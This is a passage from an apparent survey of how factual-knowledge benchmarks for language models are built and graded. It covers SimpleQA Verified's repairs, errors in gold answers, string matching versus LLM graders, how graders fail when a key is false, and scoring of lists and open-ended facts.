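| Step | Questions left | Score | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | – |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | Topics and difficulty |
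| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 | Topics and difficulty |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Topics and difficulty |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 | Topics |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 | Topics and difficulty |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 | Gold answers |
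| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 | Gold answers |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 | Gold answers |
| Drop questions that all the filter models answered | 1,000 | 55.6 | Difficulty |

The three steps that changed gold answers raised the score by 4.4 points, and the other steps together lowered it by 3.9, for a net gain of only half a point. Comparing only the first and last scores could therefore give the impression that SimpleQA's faults hardly mattered.

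The early steps dealt mainly with repetition. Besides the many questions about Colombian municipalities, SimpleQA had eight about regional transport office codes in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. When several questions cited the same page, Haas and colleagues kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, if there was one. They also preferred difficult questions when removing near-duplicates and when balancing topics. They removed 809 questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers, for reasons unrelated to quality.

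To repair the gold answers, Haas and colleagues compared the cited pages with answers from several models that could search the web. If the answer was not a number, they corrected it where they could and removed the question if it was clearly ambiguous or the sources supported different answers. They removed a question with a numeric answer if the sources did not agree with the gold answer to within 5%. They then added acceptable ranges for numeric answers, which is partly a change to the marking, since it gives credit for approximate answers. Finally, they replaced or deleted bad links, including one that led to an NFT, and corrected dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question.

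Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, when resolving conflicts. This is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers used search-enabled models to look for conflicts, and they discarded questions whose gold answers might have been right. They had also selected the 1,218 questions partly because models got them wrong, which would tend to increase the share with bad gold answers.

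The last step shows how much the choice of questions alone can change a score. To leave room for future models to improve, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all three filter models had answered correctly, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.8 points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had also answered all 73 correctly, its new score would be about 55.4, close to the reported 55.6.

### Choosing questions that models fail

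A question with a wrong gold answer looks hard, so selecting for difficulty raises the share of wrong gold answers. Test makers can limit the damage by checking gold answers after the selection, when the errors are easier to find. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for the 2,104 closed-book questions in its suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered each candidate question using search. Five open-weight models then answered without search, and the team kept only the questions on which none of them matched Gemini's answer. If Gemini was wrong, a model that knew the right answer would not match it, so the question could survive. Three people then checked each remaining question and answer against the web. They could propose a correction, which another person reviewed. The team dropped the question if the checkers found no support on Wikipedia.

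Some very hard tests have had serious problems with their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, mostly about reasoning rather than recall. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number repaired or left uncertain greatly overstates the number of false answers, because some repairs fixed flaws in wording and reviewers passed a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity. A narrower review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had an incorrect or physically meaningless answer. Zhai and colleagues reported that, after the repairs, average accuracy across eight models rose by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

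Easier tests also have errors in their answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports mistakes in fifteen of these tests. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, but the answer in the key is nine instead of six.

Selecting questions that particular models fail can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this by using one model to filter question sets and ranking other models on the remaining questions. When a ranked model was built on the same pretrained model as the filter, it usually fell several places and never rose. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also contains questions selected this way. Its makers discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered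 correctly, then wrote more without this filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

SimpleQA Verified may have the same problem. Compared with the original SimpleQA, scores fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, the only statistically significant drops among the thirteen models. GPT-4o was one of the three filter models, and so was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer as the other two. The newer Gemini models do not fit this pattern, since their scores did not fall significantly even though Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third filter model. But the filtering itself causes part of a filter model's drop, so GPT-4o's lower score should not count as evidence that it knows less than the original test suggested.

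Google DeepMind used open-weight models as filters for its newer suite because it planned to compare proprietary models, and this choice makes that comparison fairer. The test would be unfair to the five filter models because they had already failed nearly every question.

### Finding faults through disagreement

Models can also help to find bad gold answers, because a gold answer is worth rechecking when several models agree on a different one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the gold answer. An automated verifier then examined about 1,000 flagged questions. It judged the gold answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, and was uncertain in most of the rest. Changing the gold answers to match the majority would have introduced far more errors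 than it removed, because models often share a misconception.

*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) reports very different results. In that study, language models extracted facts from documents and linked each name to a database entry. When a model's link differed from the gold link, two other models judged the gold link wrong in about 65% of sampled cases. People did not check these judgments, and models may tend to agree with one another. The task is also different, since linking a name depends on the surrounding text. Neither study's percentage can be applied to factual recall, but both studies suggest investigating a disagreement before counting it as a model error.

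An audit that checks only the questions where a model disagrees with the key also finds only the faults that lower the model's score. If the model and the key share a mistake, the reply counts as correct and nobody reviews it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), the grader rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 98 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and accepted an answer on the other 104. The researchers reviewed only the rejected answers and excluded 86 questions as faulty, which raised the model's share of accepted answers from 51% to 90%. Most of that rise may be deserved, but a similar review of the 104 accepted answers might have found some that matched a faulty key. A random sample, like the one Wei and colleagues gave to their third answerer, includes questions that models get right as well as those they get wrong.

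## Matching one free-form answer to its gold answer

A correct gold answer is useful only if the grader can recognise it when the model phrases it differently. The strictest matching methods compare strings of characters, and the most flexible use a language model to judge whether two answers agree. Flexible methods reject fewer right answers, but they can also accept wrong ones.

### Comparing strings

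String methods begin with normalisation. In the usual version, which Kamalloo and colleagues describe, a program lowercases the reply and the gold answer and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". In one of their examples, the gold answer is "1995" and the reply is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." Normalisation reduces the reply to seven words, "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995". In the table, r is the normalised reply and g is the normalised gold answer.

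| Method | Rule | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Accept if r = g | Rejected |
| Containment | Accept if g appears in r as an unbroken run of words | Accepted |
| Token F1 | 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of r's words that are in g, and R is the share of g's words that are in r | P = 1/7, R = 1, F1 = 0.25 |

If there are several gold answers, the program compares the reply with each one and keeps the best result.

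Token F1 gives partial credit, so marking an answer right or wrong requires a threshold. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) compare the reply "WHO global leader" with the gold answer "World Health Organization global public health leader". They share two words, out of three in the reply and seven in the gold answer, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The reply therefore passes at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.5. Li, Mondal and colleagues also marked 1,688 replies to a reading test by hand. F1 verdicts differed from their marks on 303 replies at a threshold of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7.

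All three methods produce a false negative when the reply uses an alias that the key lacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) gives the example of a key with "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that answers "the FBI". The two share no words, so even F1 is zero. Adding "FBI" to the key fixes this and also covers "F.B.I.", because normalisation deletes the full stops. But a test maker has to think of each alias in advance. The key for one question about Beijing's former name had "Peking" but not the much older "Jicheng".

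Containment also produces false positives, because it ignores the words around the match. If the gold answer is "1995", it would accept both "Jordan did not return in 1995 but in 1996" and "It was 1993, 1994 or 1995". F1 barely separates the negated sentence, which scores 0.2, from the correct one, which scores 0.25.

Normalisation can cause mistakes. If the gold answer is "group A", deleting articles leaves only "group". Containment then accepts the wrong answer "group B", and F1 gives it 0.67.

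Some researchers require the reply to begin with the gold answer, which rules out most replies that hedge by listing several answers, but also many correct answers given in full sentences. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied both this rule and an LLM grader to the same output from three older models. Llama 3 scored 29.1% under the rule and 52.8% with the LLM grader, GPT-J scored 19.5% and 33.0%, and GPT2-XL scored 14.6% and 21.7%. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, but Llama 3's lead over GPT2-XL was 14.5 points under the rule and 31.1 with the LLM grader. Nobody compared the LLM grader's marks with human ones, so some of the extra credit may be undeserved.

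### What exact match missed

Exact match was still the standard method when Kamalloo and colleagues tested it in 2023. They gave 301 questions from Natural Questions to 12 systems, ten of which searched Wikipedia. The other two were InstructGPT answering from memory, once with no examples and once with 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt. The systems produced 1,490 different question-and-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair using a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled them.

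The human judges scored the systems 24 points higher on average than exact match did, and ranked them very differently. InstructGPT with examples rose from eleventh place, at 33.9%, to first, at 75.8%. EMDR², a search-based system that ranked first under exact match, rose from 53.2% to 73.1%. Kamalloo and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced the human ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1 and 0.75 for an LLM grader.

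They then classified the 493 answers that the human judges accepted and exact match rejected.

| Why exact match rejected a good answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Several possible answers, not all in the key | 20.6% | The US Postal Service, as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for the 50th star on the US flag |
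| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | A key that gives the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group |

Much of this is easy to fix. About a tenth of the 493 answers contained the gold answer word for word inside a longer explanation, so a check for containment would have accepted them. Another option is to write gold answers as regular expressions, patterns that allow for variations in wording. On an older set of questions with gold answers in this form, matching against the patterns ranked seven systems in almost the same order as the human judges did, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

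The LLM grader in this study was InstructGPT itself, which received the question, the gold answer and the reply, and marked the reply correct or incorrect. It rejected 149 of the 493 answers, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both did badly on questions with several possible answers, which need a different kind of marking, and on questions whose gold answer was wrong.

The LLM grader also accepted wrong answers. InstructGPT without examples tends to write long replies with extra details, some of them invented. The human judges rejected 86 of its 301 answers, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, and GPT-4 accepted nine. The InstructGPT grader made more mistakes than the gap between its score (77.1%) and the human one (71.4%) suggests, because most of them cancelled out. It accepted 232 answers in total, so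 at most 202 of them can have been among the 215 that the human judges accepted. It must therefore have rejected at least 13 right answers as well, and made at least 43 mistakes on 301 questions.

### Classifiers trained to compare answers

Before LLM graders became common, researchers trained small models to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent. One of these, BEM, uses the language model BERT and was trained on pairs of answers that people had labelled. These pairs all came from one reading test, and BEM did badly on a different one. Li and colleagues marked 1,688 replies by hand, and BEM's verdicts differed from theirs on 702 of them. It treated "Wednesday" and "Thursday" as equivalent, as well as "more" and "less", probably because such words occur in similar contexts.

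Li and colleagues thought the problem was partly a lack of clear rules about what counts as equivalent. Quiz organisers have had to write such rules because contestants complain about unfair decisions. The researchers adapted seven rules from a US quiz organisation, the television show *Jeopardy!* and an earlier research competition. The rules cover aliases, numbers, answers with less or more detail than the key, similar wording with a different meaning, irrelevant answers, and right answers missing from the key. They used GPT-4 to write examples of each rule, kept 3,989 after checking and correction, and added these to about 10,800 pairs with human labels.

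CFMatch is a simple statistical classifier trained on the examples. Its input is the words of the question and both answers, together with the token F1, precision and recall, so it can learn that the same amount of overlap is enough in some cases and not in others. CFMatch takes up less than a megabyte and marked about 10,000 replies in 14 seconds, while a BERT classifier needed 98 minutes on the same kind of processor.

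The accuracy results are less impressive. Li and colleagues collected 371 difficult rulings from *Jeopardy!*, many of which the show later reversed. CFMatch agreed with the final ruling in 36.4% of cases and exact match in 31.5%. A grader that accepted every answer would have agreed in 68.5% of cases, because that share of the answers was right.

The classifiers may also accept too many answers. On Natural Questions, the small model LLaMA 2 7B scored 4.4% by exact match, 51.6% with CFMatch and 82.8% with a BERT classifier. The BERT score is higher than the score human judges gave any of the 12 systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, ten of which could search Wikipedia. Li and colleagues were encouraged that their method often ranked newer and larger models above an older one that had led under exact match. That ranking is plausible, but it could also arise if the classifier is lenient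 with long replies, which the newer models tend to write.

### How an LLM grader marks a reply

The LLM grader for SimpleQA receives a long prompt that explains the three marks, gives examples of each, and ends with the question, the gold answer and the reply. The grader returns a single letter for its mark. Haas and colleagues use a revised version of this prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its main examples are about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the gold answer is Malia and Sasha.

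| Reply | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Malia and Sasha, but the model is not sure | Correct | It gives the right names, despite the doubt |
| Both full names, with dates of birth | Correct | The extra details do not contradict the key |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Susan contradicts the key |
| Malia | Incorrect | It presents one name as the whole answer |
| Two children, one called Malia, and the model is not sure about the other | Not attempted | It is incomplete but says nothing false |
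| Three children, whose names the model does not know | Incorrect | The number contradicts the key |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted | It does not choose between them |

A model that recalls only one of the names can therefore get two different marks, depending on whether it adds that the answer is incomplete. This matters for any score that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

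Under the prompt, the grader should ignore extra information unless it contradicts the gold answer. A reply that mentions several candidates must settle on one, which the grader then marks. A wrong answer is still incorrect if it is hedged, as in "it's possible you may mean Betsy and Olivia".

A reply may also leave out anything in the key that the question doesn't ask for or that is obvious from the question. If the question asks for a city and the key is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough. If the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife, "Michelle" is enough. The grader should also accept misspelled names, as long as it is clear who is meant.

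### Grading the same reply ten times

Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in the original SimpleQA prompt by collecting replies from several models and having the grader mark each one ten times. They set the grader's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a very high 2.0. If one mark is much more likely than the others, the grader will usually repeat it even at this setting. They then read the replies with the most inconsistent marks and found four common types.

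Some replies were right but included unnecessary detail. When a model was asked who governed Assam between two dates in 1949, it correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he had stayed in office until 1950. Other replies gave a number close to the gold answer. The gold answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars per hour, and a model calculated 180 from a rate of three per minute.

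The grader also had trouble telling wrong answers from abstentions. In one case, a model said it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán and suggested he might have played at a lower level. In another, a model was asked how many years the character Burt had worked in his department in the series *Severance*. It replied that the series never gives a number, although the gold answer is seven. That reply is a kind of refusal, but it also makes a claim that is false if the gold answer is right.

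Haas and colleagues changed the prompt to deal with these cases. The new version stresses that only the direct answer matters and requires a hedged reply to commit to one candidate. Otherwise a model could list several guesses and might get credit for the right one. The new prompt also has more examples of ways to avoid a question. It is 1,124 words long, up from 963.

This method finds replies that the grader marks inconsistently, but it cannot find mistakes that the grader makes all ten times. Only a random sample of replies would reveal those.

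### Ranges for numbers

The original SimpleQA prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. This is far too strict for some questions. One asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and its gold answer is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 too few, and the grader marked it incorrect.

Haas and colleagues replaced the general rule with an acceptable range in each numeric gold answer. For the castle question, any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now counts as correct, although the question still asks for the exact number.

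| Kind of number | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Larger quantities | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Not treated as numbers | 16 |

These margins are guidelines, and the researchers adjusted them for individual questions. A percentage makes little sense for a longitude, for example. Lilongwe's longitude is 33.77 degrees, and one per cent of that is more than 35 kilometres on the ground, so the range for that question is much narrower. The range for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is wider than the guideline suggests. The key gives 105 kilometres, and the range is 103 to 107. One model's answer was that the organisers had shortened the route to 103 kilometres because of the heat, and the new grader accepts this.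 But the model gave a different specific distance, not a rounded one, so either the key or the answer is probably mistaken.

Adding ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 (see the table of repairs), a difference of roughly 20 replies on 1,073 questions. Only about 100 questions received a margin of 1% or 5%, so the change affected perhaps one in five of them. A two-point difference between models on this test could therefore come entirely from how strictly the grader treats numbers.

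The wording of a reply still matters. If the gold answer is 120,000, with a range of 118,000 to 122,000, the grader should mark "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. According to the prompt, the vaguer reply neither confirms nor contradicts the gold answer.

### How precise an answer must be

Many questions have correct answers at several levels of detail. A person born in Lyon on 4 March 1968 was also born in France and in 1968. If a question asks only "when" or "where" the person was born, the grader must decide whether "1968" or "France" is enough. Asking "in what year" or "in which country" makes that decision easy, which is why SimpleQA required its question writers to use such wording.

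Quiz rules usually treat the gold answer as the minimum level of detail. In the version that Li and colleagues adapted, "Europe" is accepted as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the gold answer is "Europe" but not if it is "France". A more precise answer is normally accepted, so "August 3, 2009" matches "2009". This makes marking consistent, but whether a model gets credit for "France" depends on how much detail the question writer happened to record. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) lists correct but coarser answers among the things that graders miss if they compare a reply only with the gold answers.

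Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose giving each question several levels of gold answer, in a method called GRANOLA QA. For the question of where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters, the first level is the Barbican Centre, the second is London and the third is the UK. The grader finds the most precise level that the reply matches, using token F1 with a threshold, and calls its number i. It then calculates two scores:

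- Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches any level, and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if the reply matches no level.

The constant λ determines how much lower a vaguer answer scores. If λ is 0.5, "the Barbican" scores 1, "London" 0.61 and "the UK" 0.37, though all three count as accurate.

To build a test of this kind, Yona and colleagues started with 12,452 questions made from Wikidata triples. They gave Google's PaLM 2 each answer with its short Wikidata description and had it write the coarser versions. They checked the answers to 124 of the questions and found no false ones. But 6% were so vague that anyone could have guessed them from the question, such as "a music label" when the question asks for a singer's label. Another 9% were no coarser than the answer before them.

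With ordinary replies, the extra levels raised PaLM 2's accuracy by only about five points, because the model nearly always gave a precise answer even when it was wrong. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT on different occasions when the economist Mark Bils was born, and it answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right each time.

They therefore had the model reply to the same question several times, and had a language model write down what the replies had in common. For Bils, that is "1958". Under this method, the multi-level key gave PaLM 2 almost 20 points more than a key with only the most precise answer. For the medium-sized version of the model, right but coarse answers rose from 5% to 20% of the total. A test that accepts only full dates would count all of those as errors, and so would penalize a model for leaving out details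 that varied between its replies.

Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. They found that accuracy for obscure subjects fell much less with the multi-level key, and concluded that models know something about these subjects, only in less detail. Guessing could explain part of the smaller drop. Some coarse answers are hardly facts about the subject. For example, "a playwright" counts as an accurate answer to the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine*. The informativeness score reduces the credit for such answers but does not remove it.

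A general measure of similarity cannot replace the coarser gold answers. Yona and colleagues tested BLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, with only the most precise gold answer as a reference. Its average score was 0.83 for precise right answers, 0.28 for coarse right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones.

### How often LLM graders make mistakes

LLM graders agree closely with people on short answers when the gold answers are reliable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) took questions from two difficult multiple-choice tests, removed the options, and used the correct option as the gold answer. Even Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with one another. The human graders also relied on the gold answers, because the questions were too hard for them to grade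 without them. In OpenAI's check of SimpleQA, the grader wrongly rejected only 15 of 1,000 human answers.

A grading model's size matters more in some languages than in others. *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025) tested graders on pairs of short answers in Latvian and Lithuanian. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were highly accurate, while one with 12 billion missed certain nuances, especially in Lithuanian.

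High average agreement can hide serious mistakes on particular kinds of reply. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders with the original SimpleQA prompt on questions from four sets. For each question, they prepared one sentence with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They paired each sentence with the real gold answer, and then with a gold answer changed to the wrong one. The grader only had to judge whether the sentence agreed with the gold answer it was given, so it should have accepted the wrong answer when the gold answer had been changed to match.

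The table shows results for five of the graders on Natural Questions. For the middle column, GPT-5 wrote a plausible wrong answer. For the last column, the false key was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and the sentence repeated it.

| Grader | Rejects a right answer | Accepts a plausible wrong answer | Rejects a sentence that agrees with a false key |
|---|---|---|---|
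| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 1.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.7% | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.6% | 6.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.3% | 16.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion, with reasoning | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

With the real key, most graders were right more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4o was too strict and the smaller Llama model was far too lenient. If a model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and its errors were as plausible as GPT-5's, the smaller Llama grader would mark about 61 answers correct.

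When the key was false, many graders relied on what they had learned in training instead of the key. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the key had been changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The sentence being graded named Bing Russell, but GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked it incorrect. The graders were able to follow the instructions, since a grader's accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the gold answer with the grader's own answer.

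The last column exaggerates the danger, because nobody would write a key as absurd as this one. Plausible false keys caused much less trouble. The version of GPT-4.1 that Haas and colleagues use as their grader fell from 98.3% accuracy to 71.1% with random keys on Natural Questions, but only to 87.3% with plausible ones. On PopQA it fell from 99.3% to 93.4%. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly, for which a grader is less likely to have a fixed answer. For the same reason, it is probably rare in tests of obscure facts and more common in tests of well-known ones.

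When the key was false, GPT-4o accepted only 8.3% of true answers on Natural Questions. It mostly rejected both the answers that disagreed with the key and those that disagreed with its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B, by contrast, accepted 76.9% of true answers that contradicted the key on a set of science questions. The same faulty key could therefore lead to quite different scores with different graders.

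Rewording the prompt changed these results but did not solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced the drop in its accuracy from 37.3 to 22.5 points on Natural Questions with random keys. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop from 27.1 to 15.7 points on PopQA but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 on the science questions. With Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt, the drop on the science questions was 74.3 points. Changing the model was more effective. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points in any test, and Qwen 3 did much better with its built-in reasoning switched on. A current model is likely to follow the key more reliably than GPT-4o, but scores from older graders are still in circulation.

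A grader may also favour replies from related models, though this is not a good explanation of InstructGPT's marks. InstructGPT scored the answers it had written without examples in the prompt 5.7 points higher than the human judges did, but scored those it had written with examples 8 points lower. It also scored all the other systems lower than the judges did. A better explanation for the high score is that the answers written without examples were longer and contained convincing invented details. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of graders that choose the better of two replies, similarly warns that a grader may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better. A gold answer leaves less room for taste than a choice between two replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on SimpleQA Verified even though an OpenAI model marks all the replies, so favouritism towards OpenAI's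 models cannot explain its lead.

Graders can copy a gold answer's faults, but removing the gold answer would make their grading less accurate. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* cites evidence that graders without one give too much credit to wrong answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* cites a study of business and finance questions in which small graders with a gold answer did better than larger graders without one.

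## Lists and open-ended statements

Some questions have several right answers and ask for all of them. PopQA also stores more than one gold answer for some questions, but any one of them is enough. When a question asks for a list, the grader compares the model's list with a gold list and calculates two scores:

- Precision is the share of the model's items that are in the gold list.
- Recall is the share of the gold list's items that the model gives.

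Recall in this sense is a score, and is narrower than factual recall. F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two scores.

Suppose a question asks which countries border Switzerland. The gold list has Austria, France, Germany and Italy, but its writer forgot Liechtenstein.

| Reply | Score with the faulty list | Score with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | Precision 4/5, recall 4/4, F1 0.89 | Precision 5/5, recall 5/5, F1 1 |
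| All except Liechtenstein | Precision 4/4, recall 4/4, F1 1 | Precision 4/4, recall 4/5, F1 0.89 |

The faulty list ranks the two replies in the wrong order. It lowers the precision of the reply that includes Liechtenstein and gives full recall to the one that omits it.

Overall recall also depends on how the test maker combines the questions. Suppose a model gives both items on a gold list of two, and 10 of the 98 items on another. Its average recall over the two questions is about 55%, but its recall over the pooled items is 12% (12 out of 100), because pooling gives more weight to questions with long lists.

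### When a mismatch is an error

A date of birth that differs from a correct reference is wrong, but an influence missing from the reference may still be right, because a philosopher can have many influences and no reference work lists them all. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) compared birth dates and influences from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with those in Wikidata for about 1,500 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model gave Kuno Fischer's date of birth as 22 April 1824, while Wikidata has 23 July 1824. It also named Hegel and Kant as influences on Fischer, who wrote at length about both, but these answers counted as wrong because Wikidata listed no influences for him. For Carl Stumpf, the model named his teacher Franz Brentano, which also counted as wrong because Wikidata listed Bernard Bolzano.

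Boudourides looked up the unmatched answers in a second knowledge graph, DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia. DBpedia confirmed only five of the 385 unmatched influences. This is weak evidence that the other 380 are false, because DBpedia is also incomplete. The share of all the model's answers that neither source supports was 73.1% for dates of death and 89.6% for influences. Most of the unsupported dates are probably real errors, while the unsupported influences include both errors and correct answers missing from the references. Boudourides calls these shares hallucination rates, but they are unrelated to Artificial Analysis's measure of the same name.

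The denominator affects the result here too. An earlier version of the analysis divided by only the unmatched answers, which gives 99.1% for dates of death instead of 73.1%.

### Revising the lists in QUEST-LOFT

Checking the extra answers that models give can make a gold list more complete. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) did this in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* for 100 questions that combine Wikipedia categories, such as "Non American independent films that are from 1994". The model receives Wikipedia extracts about 328 possible answers, so the test is not closed-book, but closed-book lists can have the same faults.

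For each question, Scales and colleagues pooled the original gold answers with the answers from all the systems they tested. They checked each pooled answer against Wikipedia and sites such as IMDb, and gave it one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The answer clearly fits the question | Leaving it out lowers recall |
| Debatable | There are good arguments on both sides | None, because it is removed from both lists |
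| No match | The answer clearly does not fit | Giving it lowers precision |

The revision rejected 26 of the original gold answers, from 21 of the 100 questions. For a question about Soviet crime films not made in Russia, all three gold answers were wrong. For one about romantic dramas from 2004 "about media", only debatable candidates were left. After the revision, 12 questions had no clearly right answer.

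In the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply included every gold answer for 28% of the questions when it received all the documents, and for 35% when a search program first selected the most relevant ones. With the revised lists, called QUEST-LOFT-128K-Revised, these scores rose to 50% and 55%. Scales and colleagues concluded that at least a third of the original errors were due to wrong or debatable gold answers.

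That estimate is slightly too high. Failures fell from 72% to 50% in one setting and from 65% to 45% in the other, a relative drop of about 31% in both. Some of the drop may also have come from the researchers rebuilding both systems and joining passages from the same Wikipedia page, which made the task easier. Any gain from revising the gold answers must have come from removing bad ones, because adding answers makes a gold list harder to cover completely.

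Pooling misses any correct answer that is in neither the original list nor any system's reply. A later model that gives such an answer gets a lower precision score. The risk is fairly small with 328 possible answers, but much larger in a closed-book test, where a model can name anything.

### Asking for everything a model knows

A set of questions can test only what its writers thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead gave models the name of a subject and asked for all the facts they could give about it. Their test, BeQu, contains 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia and filtered for length and clarity. They tested 20 models on 500 of these.

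The prompt instructs the model to return facts as triples, like those in Wikidata. The suggested number is 50 to 100 or more for a very popular subject and perhaps five or ten for an obscure one. If the model has no information about the subject, it should return an empty list.

The reference for each subject consists of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. To measure precision, a program finds the ten passages most relevant to a triple from the model. An entailment judge, a language model that decides whether one text supports another, then labels the triple as supported, contradicted or, if the passages do neither, neutral. To measure recall, the judge decides whether the model's whole list supports a triple taken from the reference.

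No model had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 82.7%, but a recall of 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 39.3%. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, 0.378.

These recall figures depend on the size of the reference. On a sample of subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web documents held 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. With a larger reference, the same replies would have had many more facts to cover. Recall also depends on how often a model answers at all. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 subjects at low reasoning effort, where its recall was 17.2%, and for 15 at high effort, where its recall was 30.6%.

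Giordano and Razniewski then analysed the 131,636 triples that the judge had not marked as supported. The table shows these as shares of all the triples they sampled, across 20 models and five runs.

| Comparison | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's triples against the reference (precision) | 49.2% | 43.8% | 7.0% |
| Reference triples against the model's list (recall) | 19.2% | 74.9% | 5.9% |

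Only about one in seven of the unsupported triples in the first row contradicted the reference. For example, one model's output gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia lists it as 1970. Counting every unsupported triple as false would therefore give about seven times as many errors as the judge found.

Some neutral verdicts are due to the search or the judge. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. The judge also had to answer "neutral" whenever the passages conflicted. In the second row, most neutral verdicts mean that the fact was missing from the model's output.

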